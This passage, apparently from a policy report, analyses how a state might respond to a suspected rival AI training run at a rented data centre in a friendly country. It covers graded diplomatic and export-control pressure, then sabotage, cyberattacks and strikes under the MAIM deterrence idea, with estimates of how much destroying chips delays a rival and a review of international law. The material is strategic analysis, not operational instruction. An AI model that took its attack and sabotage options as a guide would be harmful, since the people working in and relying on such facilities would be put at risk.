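Secrecy is also weaker evidence in computing than in the nuclear case. Syria had few innocent reasons to put false walls around a building in the desert, whereas cloud companies promise confidentiality to nearly all their customers. Syria also had a legal duty to declare a reactor to the IAEA, but no international body requires data centres to be declared.

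A 36 per cent chance of "frontier training" means little until analysts have said how many FLOP count as frontier. Whether a building is a reactor is a yes-or-no question, but training can be any size, and the estimates for the hypothetical site differ by a factor of 44. Without a threshold, analysts also can't check afterwards whether they were right.

Unless the rival publishes the model, the monitoring state may never learn whether its technician was reliable or whether a factor of five was reasonable. A tenant can delete the records of a training run in minutes, whereas inspectors could still examine uranium from Syria's programme 19 years after the strike.

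Analysts had far longer to study Syria's reactor project than they would have to study a training run. Syria probably began construction at al-Kibar in 2001, and when it finished the pump house in August 2007, the Americans could see that the reactor might start at any time. A 90-day training run could begin and end without any change to the outside of the building that houses the computers.

The officials also considered whether North Korea was building the reactor in Syria for its own use, but decided that it was for Syria. It is normal for rented chips to be used for a foreign country's work, and the host government may neither take part in that work nor know about it. Washington could expect little from asking Damascus, which was building the reactor itself. The Malaysian or Japanese government might not know whom the work was for, but it could require the operator to tell it.

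## Putting pressure on the host government

A host government such as Malaysia's or Japan's can make an operator reveal its customers, so a monitoring state that suspects one of those customers will usually start by asking the host for help. If the host refuses or does nothing, the monitoring state can put pressure on it. The table lists seven ways to do this without using force, from the mildest to the harshest.

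| Measure | How sure to be | What a mistake would cost | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private question to the host | 9% | Some embarrassment, and the tenant may hear of it | Mostly |
| Sharing intelligence with the host | 17% | A source or method exposed for nothing | No |
| Demand for the operator's records | 33% | Innocent customers lose their confidentiality | Partly |
| Conditions on new chip licences | 50% | Paperwork, delays and lost customers | Yes |
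| Blacklisting the operator | 67% | An honest company may fail | Only on paper |
| Stopping chip exports to the country | 75% | Every local buyer suffers, and some find other suppliers | Slowly |
| Trade penalties | 90% | Unrelated industries suffer, and the host may retaliate | Slowly |

The percentages come from the threshold for acting, *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*), where *B* is the possible gain and *C* is the loss from a mistake. The loss rises from a tenth of the gain for asking a question to nine times the gain for imposing trade penalties. These ratios are illustrative, and a government with more at stake would accept lower thresholds.

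The pressure a monitoring government can justify also depends on what it is sure of. Suspecting that the rival is training a frontier model at the site is enough to justify asking questions or demanding records. Blacklisting punishes the operator, so it should be used only if the operator knew about the training or avoided finding out. An export ban or a trade penalty punishes the host country, which is hard to defend unless the host government knew about the training and let it go on.

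For the hypothetical 100-megawatt site, the probability that the training was real was 36 per cent after one technician's report, enough for the first three measures, and 74 per cent after two independent reports. Suppose that, if the training is real, the operator had a 50 per cent chance of knowing about it and the host government a 20 per cent chance. The probability that the operator is guilty is then 0.74 × 0.5, or 37 per cent, and the probability that the government is guilty is 15 per cent. The monitoring state could reasonably demand records and attach conditions to new licences, but it would be far from justified in blacklisting the operator or punishing the country.

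### Why a question needs evidence with it

A host government may be unable to answer a general question about who uses its data centres. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry didn't yet have details of local data centres' customers in China. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times found this understandable, because operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had promised them confidentiality. A host in that position needs a company name, a building or a list of serial numbers to look for.

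Malaysia and Singapore have both said they needed more information from Washington. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said of the alleged re-exports that "we want to know who", and that he would need to see shipping documents before he could proceed, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government had asked the Americans for information about Megaspeed and "not all of it was forthcoming", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Singapore's police had concluded in February 2026 that they lacked the evidence to show that Alice Huang, a former executive of the company, had committed offences over false declarations. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. Nobody outside the Singaporean and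 American governments can tell whether the missing information would have changed that result.

Washington may have had good reasons to withhold its evidence, such as its own criminal investigation or an informant to protect. Sharing intelligence is also the only mild measure in the table that a government can't reverse. But a government that withholds evidence can't treat the host's failure to act as proof of bad faith.

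### Blacklists and delay

Blacklisting a company is legally easy to reverse, but the damage to its business is hard to undo because lenders and customers leave at once. In January 2021 the Pentagon put Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, on a list of companies with military ties, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The evidence included Xiaomi's work on 5G and AI and an award its founder had received for service to the state. A federal judge suspended the decision in March, and the Pentagon dropped it in May. Xiaomi was large enough to survive those four months and pay for the lawsuit, but a small cloud company in Johor might not be.

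A host government can add to the effect of an American blacklisting. After Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies in November 2026, Malaysia promised to tell its data centre operators not to house the companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That would affect chips the companies already have, which the American listing alone can't do. It would also increase the harm if the listing were wrong. Malaysia already disputes one detail, saying that only two of the three companies Washington called Malaysian are Malaysian.

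The listing had less effect on Megaspeed's supply of new chips. Nvidia says it had already stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*.

Taking the measures one at a time is fair to the host but slow. If the monitoring state waited three weeks for a result from each, it would reach the fifth measure after 84 days, when a 90-day training run was almost over. Licence conditions avoid this delay if they are in place before anybody suspects anything, because an operator that already reports its customers' chip-hours every month can't stall with correspondence until a training run ends.

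### Taiwan's reactor, 1988

American pressure has closed a secret programme in a friendly territory before. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, left for the United States with the help of the CIA, which he had been informing for years about Taiwan's work towards a nuclear weapon. The institute ran a 40-megawatt research reactor from Canada, similar to the one India had used to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. It had also begun work on a small installation to extract plutonium from used fuel, although Taiwan had promised Washington not to.

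Taiwan's president, Chiang Ching-kuo, died a few days after Chang left. American officials almost immediately pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to shut the reactor for good, give up the extraction work and let American experts check. Lee's government agreed. The reactor never ran again, and Taiwan sent its heavy water, which the reactor couldn't run without, to the United States. Taiwan went on denying that it had been building a bomb.

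The evidence was much better than a technician's report from Johor. Chang was senior enough to know what the work was for, and American officials had suspected the institute for over a decade. A mistake would also have done fairly little harm, since Taiwan would have lost only a research reactor. If the suspicion was true and Washington had done nothing, a Taiwanese bomb might have provoked China to attack. Because *B* was so much larger than *C*, the Americans could have acted on weaker evidence than they had.

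The United States also had a great deal to withhold from Taiwan, which depended on it for weapons and for the enriched uranium in its power stations. Taiwan had few other supporters after the United States moved its embassy to Beijing in 1979.

The same history supports the main argument against pressure, which is that the host may promise to stop and then continue in secret. Washington had first confronted Taiwan in 1976 and 1977. Chiang promised not to extract plutonium, and Taiwan took apart a laboratory and shut the reactor for a time. Within ten years the institute had secretly resumed the work. The second round of pressure succeeded because an insider had told the Americans what to demand, and because they insisted on closing the reactor instead of accepting another promise. They also gave up the insider, who could never report from the institute again.

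Taiwan's government owned the reactor and could order its staff to turn it off. Malaysia's government would have to act against a private operator and a foreign tenant, and the tenant could open an account with a computing provider in another country the same week.

### G42 and its Chinese partners

G42, the Emirati company that is to build the Abu Dhabi campus, had close ties to China until late 2023. It used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese maker of network gear and AI chips, and had worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI on Covid tests. Its investment fund held shares in ByteDance. American officials worried that American technology would reach China through G42, and they raised this with its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is also the UAE's national security adviser. In January 2024 the chairman of a congressional committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider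 blacklisting G42, which denied wrongdoing.

By then G42 had largely given in. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In February 2024 it said it had sold its Chinese shares. In April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, and the two companies signed a binding security agreement worked out with the American and Emirati governments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale to G42 of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, or their equivalent.

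Washington never published proof that G42 had passed technology to China, and with this approach it didn't need to. Even if the suspicion was false, G42 lost some Chinese suppliers but gained American chips and a rich partner. Offering a reward makes a mistaken suspicion less harmful, so a government can act with less certainty.

It is less clear how complete the break was. Another Abu Dhabi firm chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly took over the fund that had held the Chinese shares, so some of the connections may have moved to that firm. Outsiders can count Huawei equipment in a building more easily than they can trace business relationships within one ruling family.

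G42 was also unusually easy to pressure. Its chairman was one of the most powerful men in the government, so the Americans could press the operator and the host government in one conversation. In Malaysia, the operator may be a Singaporean company whose executives the trade minister has never met.

### The licence duty for five countries

The remote access rule of November 2026 puts pressure on whole countries. It separately requires a licence for chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because of what BIS calls "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It says these countries could face import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the American export system, and that the companies and people involved could face blacklisting and temporary export bans.

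The rule gives hosts a reason to cooperate. When BIS reviews a licence application for one of the five countries, it will consider how effective that country's export controls are and how well it coordinates with BIS on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. BIS can also add countries to the list, The National Law Review notes, so a neighbour that accepted the displaced Chinese tenants might soon face the same duty.

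Singapore gave the fullest response. The day after the announcement, Wong offered to help America check companies there and said of the chips in the country's data centres, "We know exactly how they are deployed", according to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. A week later he said the two governments were working on a way for America to "do its own enforcement", because Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls. His offer covers only a small part of the trade. In the third quarter of 2024, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, but products shipped there accounted for less than 1 per cent of the total, according to The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*. Wong admitted that Singapore doesn't fully know where the rest went.

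Malaysia also accepted the rule. Johari said that operators should comply and that he would inform all 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had communicated the requirements. On 25 November the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg, "We will comply". He said Malaysia had not approved the shipments in question and was tightening its controls.

Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the country would scrutinise data centres that import advanced chips and act against any that re-export them. But she also said that Thailand would talk to the Americans "to make sure that the chips are coming", according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. Thailand's central bank stressed that the US export rule is not a complete ban and calls for extra documents from companies, 聯合新聞網's *美國收緊AI晶片出口管制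 泰國央行：影響仍待評估* reports.

Indonesia said it was nonaligned, a friend of the United States and ready to discuss the rule. Southeast Asian reports on the rule quote no Brazilian official. Brazil's place on the list may be connected to the very large data centre that ByteDance's TikTok has planned in the north-eastern state of Ceará, though this is a guess.

China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and misusing export controls, and said Beijing would take necessary measures to protect its interests. The commerce ministry warned of damage to semiconductor supply chains and urged consultation, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*. Both ministries directed their complaints at Washington, which leaves the hosts room to comply without openly quarrelling with China.

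### What changed in the first weeks

Within ten days, Nvidia halted server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. This went further than the rule, since BIS had only asked for licences. Nvidia declined to comment. An executive at a cloud provider complained that there was "no guidance on execution" and that nobody knew how to apply for a licence, according to the Financial Times report carried by CNA. Bankers stopped about $500 million of credit for Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, and ByteDance may drop the deal.

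This matters for judging how much harm a mistake could do. A government may intend only to set licence conditions (the fourth measure in the table) but end up with an export stop (the sixth), because companies that fear a penalty do more than the law requires. The halt also treated all four countries alike. Neither Singapore, which had offered inspections, nor Indonesia, which had offered to talk, could get new servers.

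The licence requirement falls mostly on local organisations, because American-owned operators are exempt but regional cloud companies, telephone companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want their own chips are not. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* reports that Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, expects delays of months for new projects with Chinese links. More of the region's computing will probably end up with American operators, whose records Washington can obtain. That helps Washington with monitoring, but a host that wanted its own AI industry will see it as a loss.

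Hosts also have to guess what Washington wants, because its agencies disagree. According to BIS (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal this was unprecedented and showed that the Commerce Department had resisted to the end. Commerce will now decide on the licences. Washington has also been approving chip sales to China. HeadTopics reports that, according to data released by a congressional committee, the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026. These were not Nvidia's best models, but a Malaysian minister might still ask why his country should turn away Chinese customers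 when Washington lets American companies supply them.

The trade penalties were still only a threat in early December. BIS gave existing data centres 90 days to get a licence, which is long enough for a complete training run.

### Does pressure make hosts hide more?

Critics of pressure expect hosts to respond by concealing what happens on their territory, buying chips from China, or refusing to help any longer. Any of these would leave the monitoring state knowing less. Supporters reply that hosts need American chips too much to do any of them.

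Taiwan's conduct after 1977 is the best evidence of concealment, but Taiwan was hiding its own weapons programme. Malaysia's government has no comparable reason to protect a Chinese company's training run. Malaysian data centre operators do have a reason, because they would lose a paying tenant, and a government that fears for its data centre industry might choose not to look closely. The threat against countries that "tolerate evasion" could encourage this, because a government can't tolerate evasion it doesn't know about, so ministers may be safer not knowing who the operators' customers are. BIS could remove that incentive by promising not to punish a host for a violation it finds and reports.

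The evidence on Chinese chips as an alternative is mixed. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's chips. Her office withdrew the statement a day later, after it drew attention in Washington, and the trade ministry said the project was a private one. Some people in Malaysia were attracted to Huawei's chips, but the government didn't want to be seen choosing them. Supply was another obstacle. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for customers in China. That figure is now old, and a longer halt in Nvidia's deliveries would give Huawei a stronger reason to export.

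If the operator switched to Huawei chips, monitoring would become harder because the operator would no longer depend on Washington for its next delivery, and Malaysia's planned disclosure law would not cover the chips. The rival would, however, be able to do less training, since Chinese developers rarely use Chinese chips to pre-train large models.

There is little sign yet that hosts have stopped cooperating. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand all promised more checks within about ten days of the rule. These promises are weak evidence, because a government that planned to do nothing would say much the same. The instruction to cut off the blacklisted companies would be better evidence once Malaysia has carried it out, because Malaysian landlords lose rent by it. Hosts also remain open to working with China. In the week of the rule, Wong said that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN)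 had agreed to China's proposal to make 2027 a year of AI cooperation, and called China "a leader in AI applications", according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*.

A chip ban is a weaker threat against a host government than against a company that runs data centres. Data centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Yet the bank CIMB estimated that even six months of disruption, with a quarter of ongoing construction postponed, would lower Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by only 0.19 percentage points, in an economy that has been growing at about 5 per cent a year. An operator in Johor could not run its business without the chips, but the government could do without them if it thought the American demands intolerable. This helps to explain why BIS added the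 threat of import restrictions.

Dependence also varies with timing, and pressure works best on a host that has yet to buy its chips and choose its tenants. Thailand had only just begun to allocate electricity to new data centres when the rule came out. In 聯合新聞網's *美晶片管制牽動AI布局 泰國資料中心協會：台灣具優勢*, the vice president of the Thai data centre association said operators could therefore still change their mix of customers, and would have been hit much harder if they had already signed contracts with Chinese companies. Much of the capacity in Malaysia already has its chips and tenants.

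On this evidence, supporters of pressure are right that hosts will comply, at least for now, but the monitoring state won't necessarily learn more as a result. An operator can comply by dropping its Chinese customers without telling anyone who they were, and the customers then look for chips elsewhere. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh reports a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented chips abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026, and that about three quarters of China's overseas computing would be in Southeast Asia. Together, these figures would put about 19 per cent of China's AI computing there. Nobody has a precise figure for how much of the host countries' data centre capacity is linked to China. *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (Thailand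 Business News, 2026) puts the share across the region at anywhere from 32 to 63 per cent.

The licence applications due by 17 February 2027 will be an early test. If many operators apply and name their Chinese customers, BIS will know more about this computing than it ever has. If few apply and the Chinese tenants disappear from the region's data centres, Washington will have to look for them again.

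## Sabotage or attack on a data centre in an allied country

If the host government won't act, or there seems to be no time to ask it, the monitoring state could try to stop the training by hacking the data centre, sending agents to damage it, or bombing it. No government is publicly known to have done any of these to stop AI training. Several American researchers nevertheless expect such attacks, and some think the threat of them could keep the peace. They mostly have in mind attacks on the rival's own territory, but the hypothetical 100-megawatt site is in a friendly country, and a company from the rival state uses only a fifth of its chips.

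### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their version of the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name copies mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Their argument goes roughly like this:

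1. A state that had superintelligence well before anyone else could dominate even rivals with nuclear weapons. If it lost control of the system, everyone would suffer.
2. Rivals would see the project coming, because it needs huge data centres and because spies can get into AI companies.
3. Sabotage is easier than defence, since data centres are large, exposed and slow to replace.
4. Rivals will therefore sabotage any project that looks likely to succeed.
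5. Each state expects this, so none of them races.

The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder that starts with spying and rises to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres. Starting low leaves time to negotiate. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make the ladder clear in advance, allow inspections, and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

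### Objections and replies

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and find most of them missing or doubtful in AI. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a company can enlarge its training runs gradually without crossing an obvious line. A rival may not see the work, or may misjudge how dangerous it is. Sabotage may also fail, and the threat of it may not be believable. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might prefer to risk American superintelligence rather than nuclear war.

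A commenter replying to their article proposes drawing a clear line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. The commenter argues that such a project would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. Another reply is that vague lines can also deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian drone must do before a member shoots it down, yet Russia would probably send more drones if it knew that no member would shoot them down.

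That second reply is reasonable for two governments that watch each other closely, but much weaker for a host such as Malaysia, which can't be deterred from allowing a training run it doesn't know about.

The drone example comes from Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. He reduces the argument to three claims and estimates how likely each one is if the earlier ones are true:

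- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
- China will then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's judgements, and he notes that the claims affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to hit back. He also gives reasons why China might never reach the second step. Even a superintelligent system might be unable to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, and China may believe that it can copy or steal American models fast enough to keep up.

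Frelinger and Mueller (2026), analysts at the American research organisation RAND, would rather prepare to survive a rival's progress than threaten to stop it. Their paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against the military uses of a rival's AI. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where a state whose forces can ride out a first attack has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war.

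Supporters of MAIM can answer that resilience is no use if superintelligence would overcome any defence. Much of the disagreement depends on whether it would, and nobody has evidence either way. For American companies in the Gulf, resilience would at least mean having spare capacity somewhere else. It would also make a wrong guess by Washington about a Chinese tenant in Johor less dangerous, though it wouldn't reveal what the tenant is doing.

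### How long an attack would delay the rival

A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how much time an attacker could gain by destroying chips. It works in four steps:

1. Set the amount of computing needed to train a superintelligent model, allowing for better software.
2. Project how much computing the United States and China will have. The model starts with China at about 14 per cent of the world's total and lowers that to 9 per cent by the time of the attack, on the assumption that export controls will partly work.
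3. Project how fast software improves, which depends partly on how much computing is available for experiments.
4. Remove some of the chips and see how much later the country reaches the target.

Destroying between 50 and 90 per cent of a country's existing chips does little to delay superintelligence, because the country adds more computing each year than it did the year before. Attacks on chip factories cause much longer delays if they come early, but they achieve less close to superintelligence because the country has already installed most of the chips it needs. No attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than about three years in any scenario, including the harshest, in which the attacker destroys 90 per cent of the chips and then 90 per cent of the new ones every month.

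The attacked government can also seize the surviving chips. Giving nine tenths of them to its leading AI company nearly offsets the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories. If the attacker hit only the factories, the company could end up with more computing than it would have had in peacetime.

The three-year figure depends on several forecasts about a technology that doesn't exist yet. The model assumes that AI will speed up its own development and that the defender will keep building data centres as planned. It covers only attacks on chips and factories. If frightened investors stopped paying for new data centres, or if software improved more slowly, the delay would probably be longer.

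A much simpler calculation shows why destroyed chips matter less than one might expect, and it can be applied to a third country. Suppose the rival's computing doubles every year and new chips keep arriving as planned. Let *s* be the share of its computing that the attack destroys, and *m* the computing its goal requires, as a multiple of what it had before the attack. Without an attack, the rival has 2ᵗ times its original computing after *t* years and reaches its goal after log₂ *m* years. With an attack it has 2ᵗ − *s*, and needs log₂ (*m* + *s*) years. The difference is

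**delay in years = log₂ (1 + s ÷ m).**

The 10,000 rented chips at the hypothetical site would be about 0.35 per cent of China's computing, if China has 14 per cent of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide and all chips are equally powerful. The Institute for Progress forecasts quoted earlier put about 19 per cent of China's AI computing in Southeast Asia.

| What the attack destroys | Share of China's computing | Delay if the goal needs today's computing | Delay if it needs four times as much |
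|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant's chips at the hypothetical site | 0.35% | 2 days | half a day |
| All Chinese-rented chips in Southeast Asia | 19% | 3 months | 3–4 weeks |
| Nine tenths of all China's chips | 90% | 11 months | 3–4 months |

Even an attack on every Chinese-rented chip in Southeast Asia would fall well short of the six months in Delaney's second claim, and it would mean attacking several friendly countries at once.

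These figures are for a whole country. A start-up with all its computing in one building would lose far more than two days. It could restart from its last saved copy of the model, if it kept one elsewhere, but it would have to find another 10,000 chips. With supplies as tight as they were in late 2026, that could take months. Beijing could not seize surviving chips in Johor for its leading company, because they belong to foreign firms and are outside China. An attack might therefore hurt one company badly, but it would hardly slow China's AI development.

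### What the CNAS study proposes

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), considers how AGI might change the competition between the United States and China. Its author, Jacob Stokes, who worked in the Obama administration, recommends an exercise in which officials work out when and how they could keep China from building AGI. He also wants them to prepare to steal or copy the technology in case China builds it first. But he doubts one of MAIM's premises, that AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might not always work.

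According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes writes in the study that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and that missiles and bombs would be the final and most dangerous option. TechRadar's headline makes this sound like a plan, but Stokes is listing options and warning of the danger.

Stokes said at an online event in early September that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should examine scenarios for disrupting Chinese work on AGI, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. He said they should also start to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such action. Chinese state media took little notice that he was calling for preparation. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers* called talk of using force against civilian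 infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism".

An exercise does not commit anyone to an attack, and it could show officials how little they would know when deciding whether to attack. It would be even more useful if one of the imaginary data centres were in Japan or Malaysia, because the players would then have to decide whether to tell the host government.

### Who is attacked, and who may hit back

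An American missile strike on the hypothetical site in Johor would be an attack on Malaysia, while the Chinese tenant would lose the use of some rented chips.

Malaysia would have the right to defend itself. Other states could use force to help it only if it declared itself the victim of an armed attack and asked for help, as the International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). China would not have a separate right of self-defence just because a Chinese company was renting there. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the same court said that an attack on an American-owned tanker flying another country's flag was not in itself an attack on the United States. By the same reasoning, a Chinese attack on the Abu Dhabi campus would be an attack on the UAE, even if American companies owned every chip. In practice the United States would surely respond, particularly if Americans had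 died, and the UAE would probably ask it to.

An American attack on a treaty ally would be even stranger. Under its 1960 treaty with Japan, the United States has to act against an armed attack on territory that Japan administers, so bombing a data centre in Osaka would mean attacking a country it had promised to defend. Malaysia has no such treaty with the United States, but under the Five Power Defence Arrangements of 1971, three of America's closest partners, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, would have to consult with Malaysia and Singapore about how to respond to an American attack on either.

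Israel's attack on Qatar in September 2025 gives some idea of the political consequences. Israeli aircraft struck a building in Doha where leaders of the Palestinian group Hamas were meeting. The leaders survived, but a Qatari security officer died. Qatar, an American partner with a large American air base, was hosting the Hamas leaders as a mediator. Israel's prime minister apologised to Qatar within three weeks, and President Trump then signed an order promising to treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States.

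Damaging the data centre would also mainly hurt parties other than the Chinese tenant. The tenant uses only 10,000 of the hypothetical site's 50,000 Blackwell chips, worth about $500 million, and owns none of them. The other 40,000, worth about $2 billion, serve other customers, perhaps including a bank or the host government. MAIM's advice to build in remote places doesn't help much here, because data centres in Johor attract customers partly by being next to Singapore.

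If a government is going to attack a rival's computing at all, there is a serious argument for doing it abroad. Delaney expects the fiercest retaliation after strikes on American soil, and a strike on a foreign site might seem less escalatory. China might accept the loss of a rented data centre in Johor more calmly than a missile strike in Inner Mongolia. But the attack would also do less damage to China's AI, and Beijing could present itself as Malaysia's defender. A willing host can order the operator to cut the power, which stops the run at once and harms only the data centre's customers. Force would therefore help only if the host refused or couldn't be told in time, and the attacker would need to be much surer than the 90 per cent suggested for trade penalties.

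### Iran's attacks on Amazon, March 2026

Iran has already attacked American data centres in third countries. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Another drone damaged a third in Bahrain when it struck nearby. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service in the region had outages, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world.

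These were acts of war, not responses to AI training. Fars, an Iranian news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Iran did not claim that anyone was training a dangerous model there. The buildings ran ordinary cloud services for thousands of customers, and outsiders can't tell whether any of those services mattered to the American war effort. TechRadar claims that the attacks knocked American "warfighting capabilities" offline but offers no evidence.

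Iran later threatened further attacks. On 11 March another news agency, Tasnim, listed offices and data centres of American technology companies as possible targets. In early April the Revolutionary Guards threatened to attack the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States attacked Iran's power stations.

The UAE had said in January that it would not let anyone use its territory to attack Iran, but Iran attacked it anyway. The UAE then closed its embassy in Tehran and withdrew its ambassador. The Gulf states also went to the United Nations Security Council, which on 11 March condemned Iran's attacks on them, with China and Russia abstaining. The host countries blamed Iran for the damage rather than the American company whose presence had made them a target.

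The attacks prove that commercial data centres in friendly countries are easy to damage. They are much weaker evidence of what a government would do in peacetime if it only had a suspicion about a training run. Iran was already at war with the United States and had little left to fear from escalation, whereas fear of escalation is the main thing that would hold back Washington or Beijing.

### Covert sabotage in a friendly country

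A covert attack seems to avoid these problems, since the monitoring state can deny it and the host may prefer not to accuse an ally. France tried one in New Zealand on 10 July 1985, when its agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour because the environmental group Greenpeace planned to sail it in protest against French nuclear tests in the Pacific. A photographer on board drowned.

New Zealand's police arrested two of the agents within days, and both pleaded guilty to manslaughter. France denied responsibility until September, when its defence minister resigned. It also obstructed imports from New Zealand while it tried to get the agents back. Both governments asked the UN secretary-general to settle the dispute, and in 1986 he ruled that France must apologise and pay New Zealand $7 million, and that the agents should spend three years on a French island base. France brought both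 home early. Greenpeace had meanwhile sent other ships to the test site.

The ship that France sabotaged was private property in a friendly country, as a rented data hall would be, and the sabotage didn't stop the activity France objected to. The consequences for France were fairly small, and a government that believed superintelligence was at stake might think similar consequences well worth accepting. But the ship was easy to replace, and a tenant with money could easily replace 10,000 rented chips too.

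Hackers might leave less evidence than agents with explosives. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make attacks harder to trace, since it could imitate another country's methods. This could lead Malaysia to blame the wrong state. Malicious software can also spread beyond its target. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. It also infected thousands of computers in Indonesia and India, although it did little harm there. At a shared data centre, an attack on one customer could spread to others in the same building.

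### What the law says about force

The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids states to use or threaten force against each other. The two exceptions are action authorised by the Security Council and self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". China and the United States can each veto a Council decision, so an attacker would have to rely on self-defence.

The UN Charter's ban on threats of force is a problem for MAIM. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening to use force is illegal if using it would be. A government might therefore break the Charter just by publishing an escalation ladder with missile strikes at the top.

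Training a model is not an armed attack. Many governments accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, and they usually trace the test for this to the *Caroline* case, which involved a strike on a friendly country's territory. In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River into New York and burned the *Caroline*, a private American ship that was supplying rebels in Canada. One American died. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A 90-day training run does not meet this test because it leaves ample time to deliberate.

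A defender of strikes could argue that superintelligence makes Webster's test obsolete, because the victim might already be helpless by the time an attack was imminent. Some lawyers do read "imminent" as the last chance to prevent an attack, however far off the attack may be. Even that reading requires good reason to expect an attack, and the ability to build a powerful model is not evidence of a plan to use it against anyone. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building a nuclear weapon, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the strike. The strike on al-Kibar in 2007 drew far less protest, but few governments defended it as lawful.

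Cyber operations are harder to classify. If malicious software destroyed thousands of chips, most governments would probably regard it as a use of force, because a bomb would have had the same result. It is less clear how they would treat software that only spoiled a training run. France holds that such an intrusion can violate the host's sovereignty. Britain says that international law has no separate rule on sovereignty for cyber operations, so an intrusion is unlawful only if it breaks some other rule.

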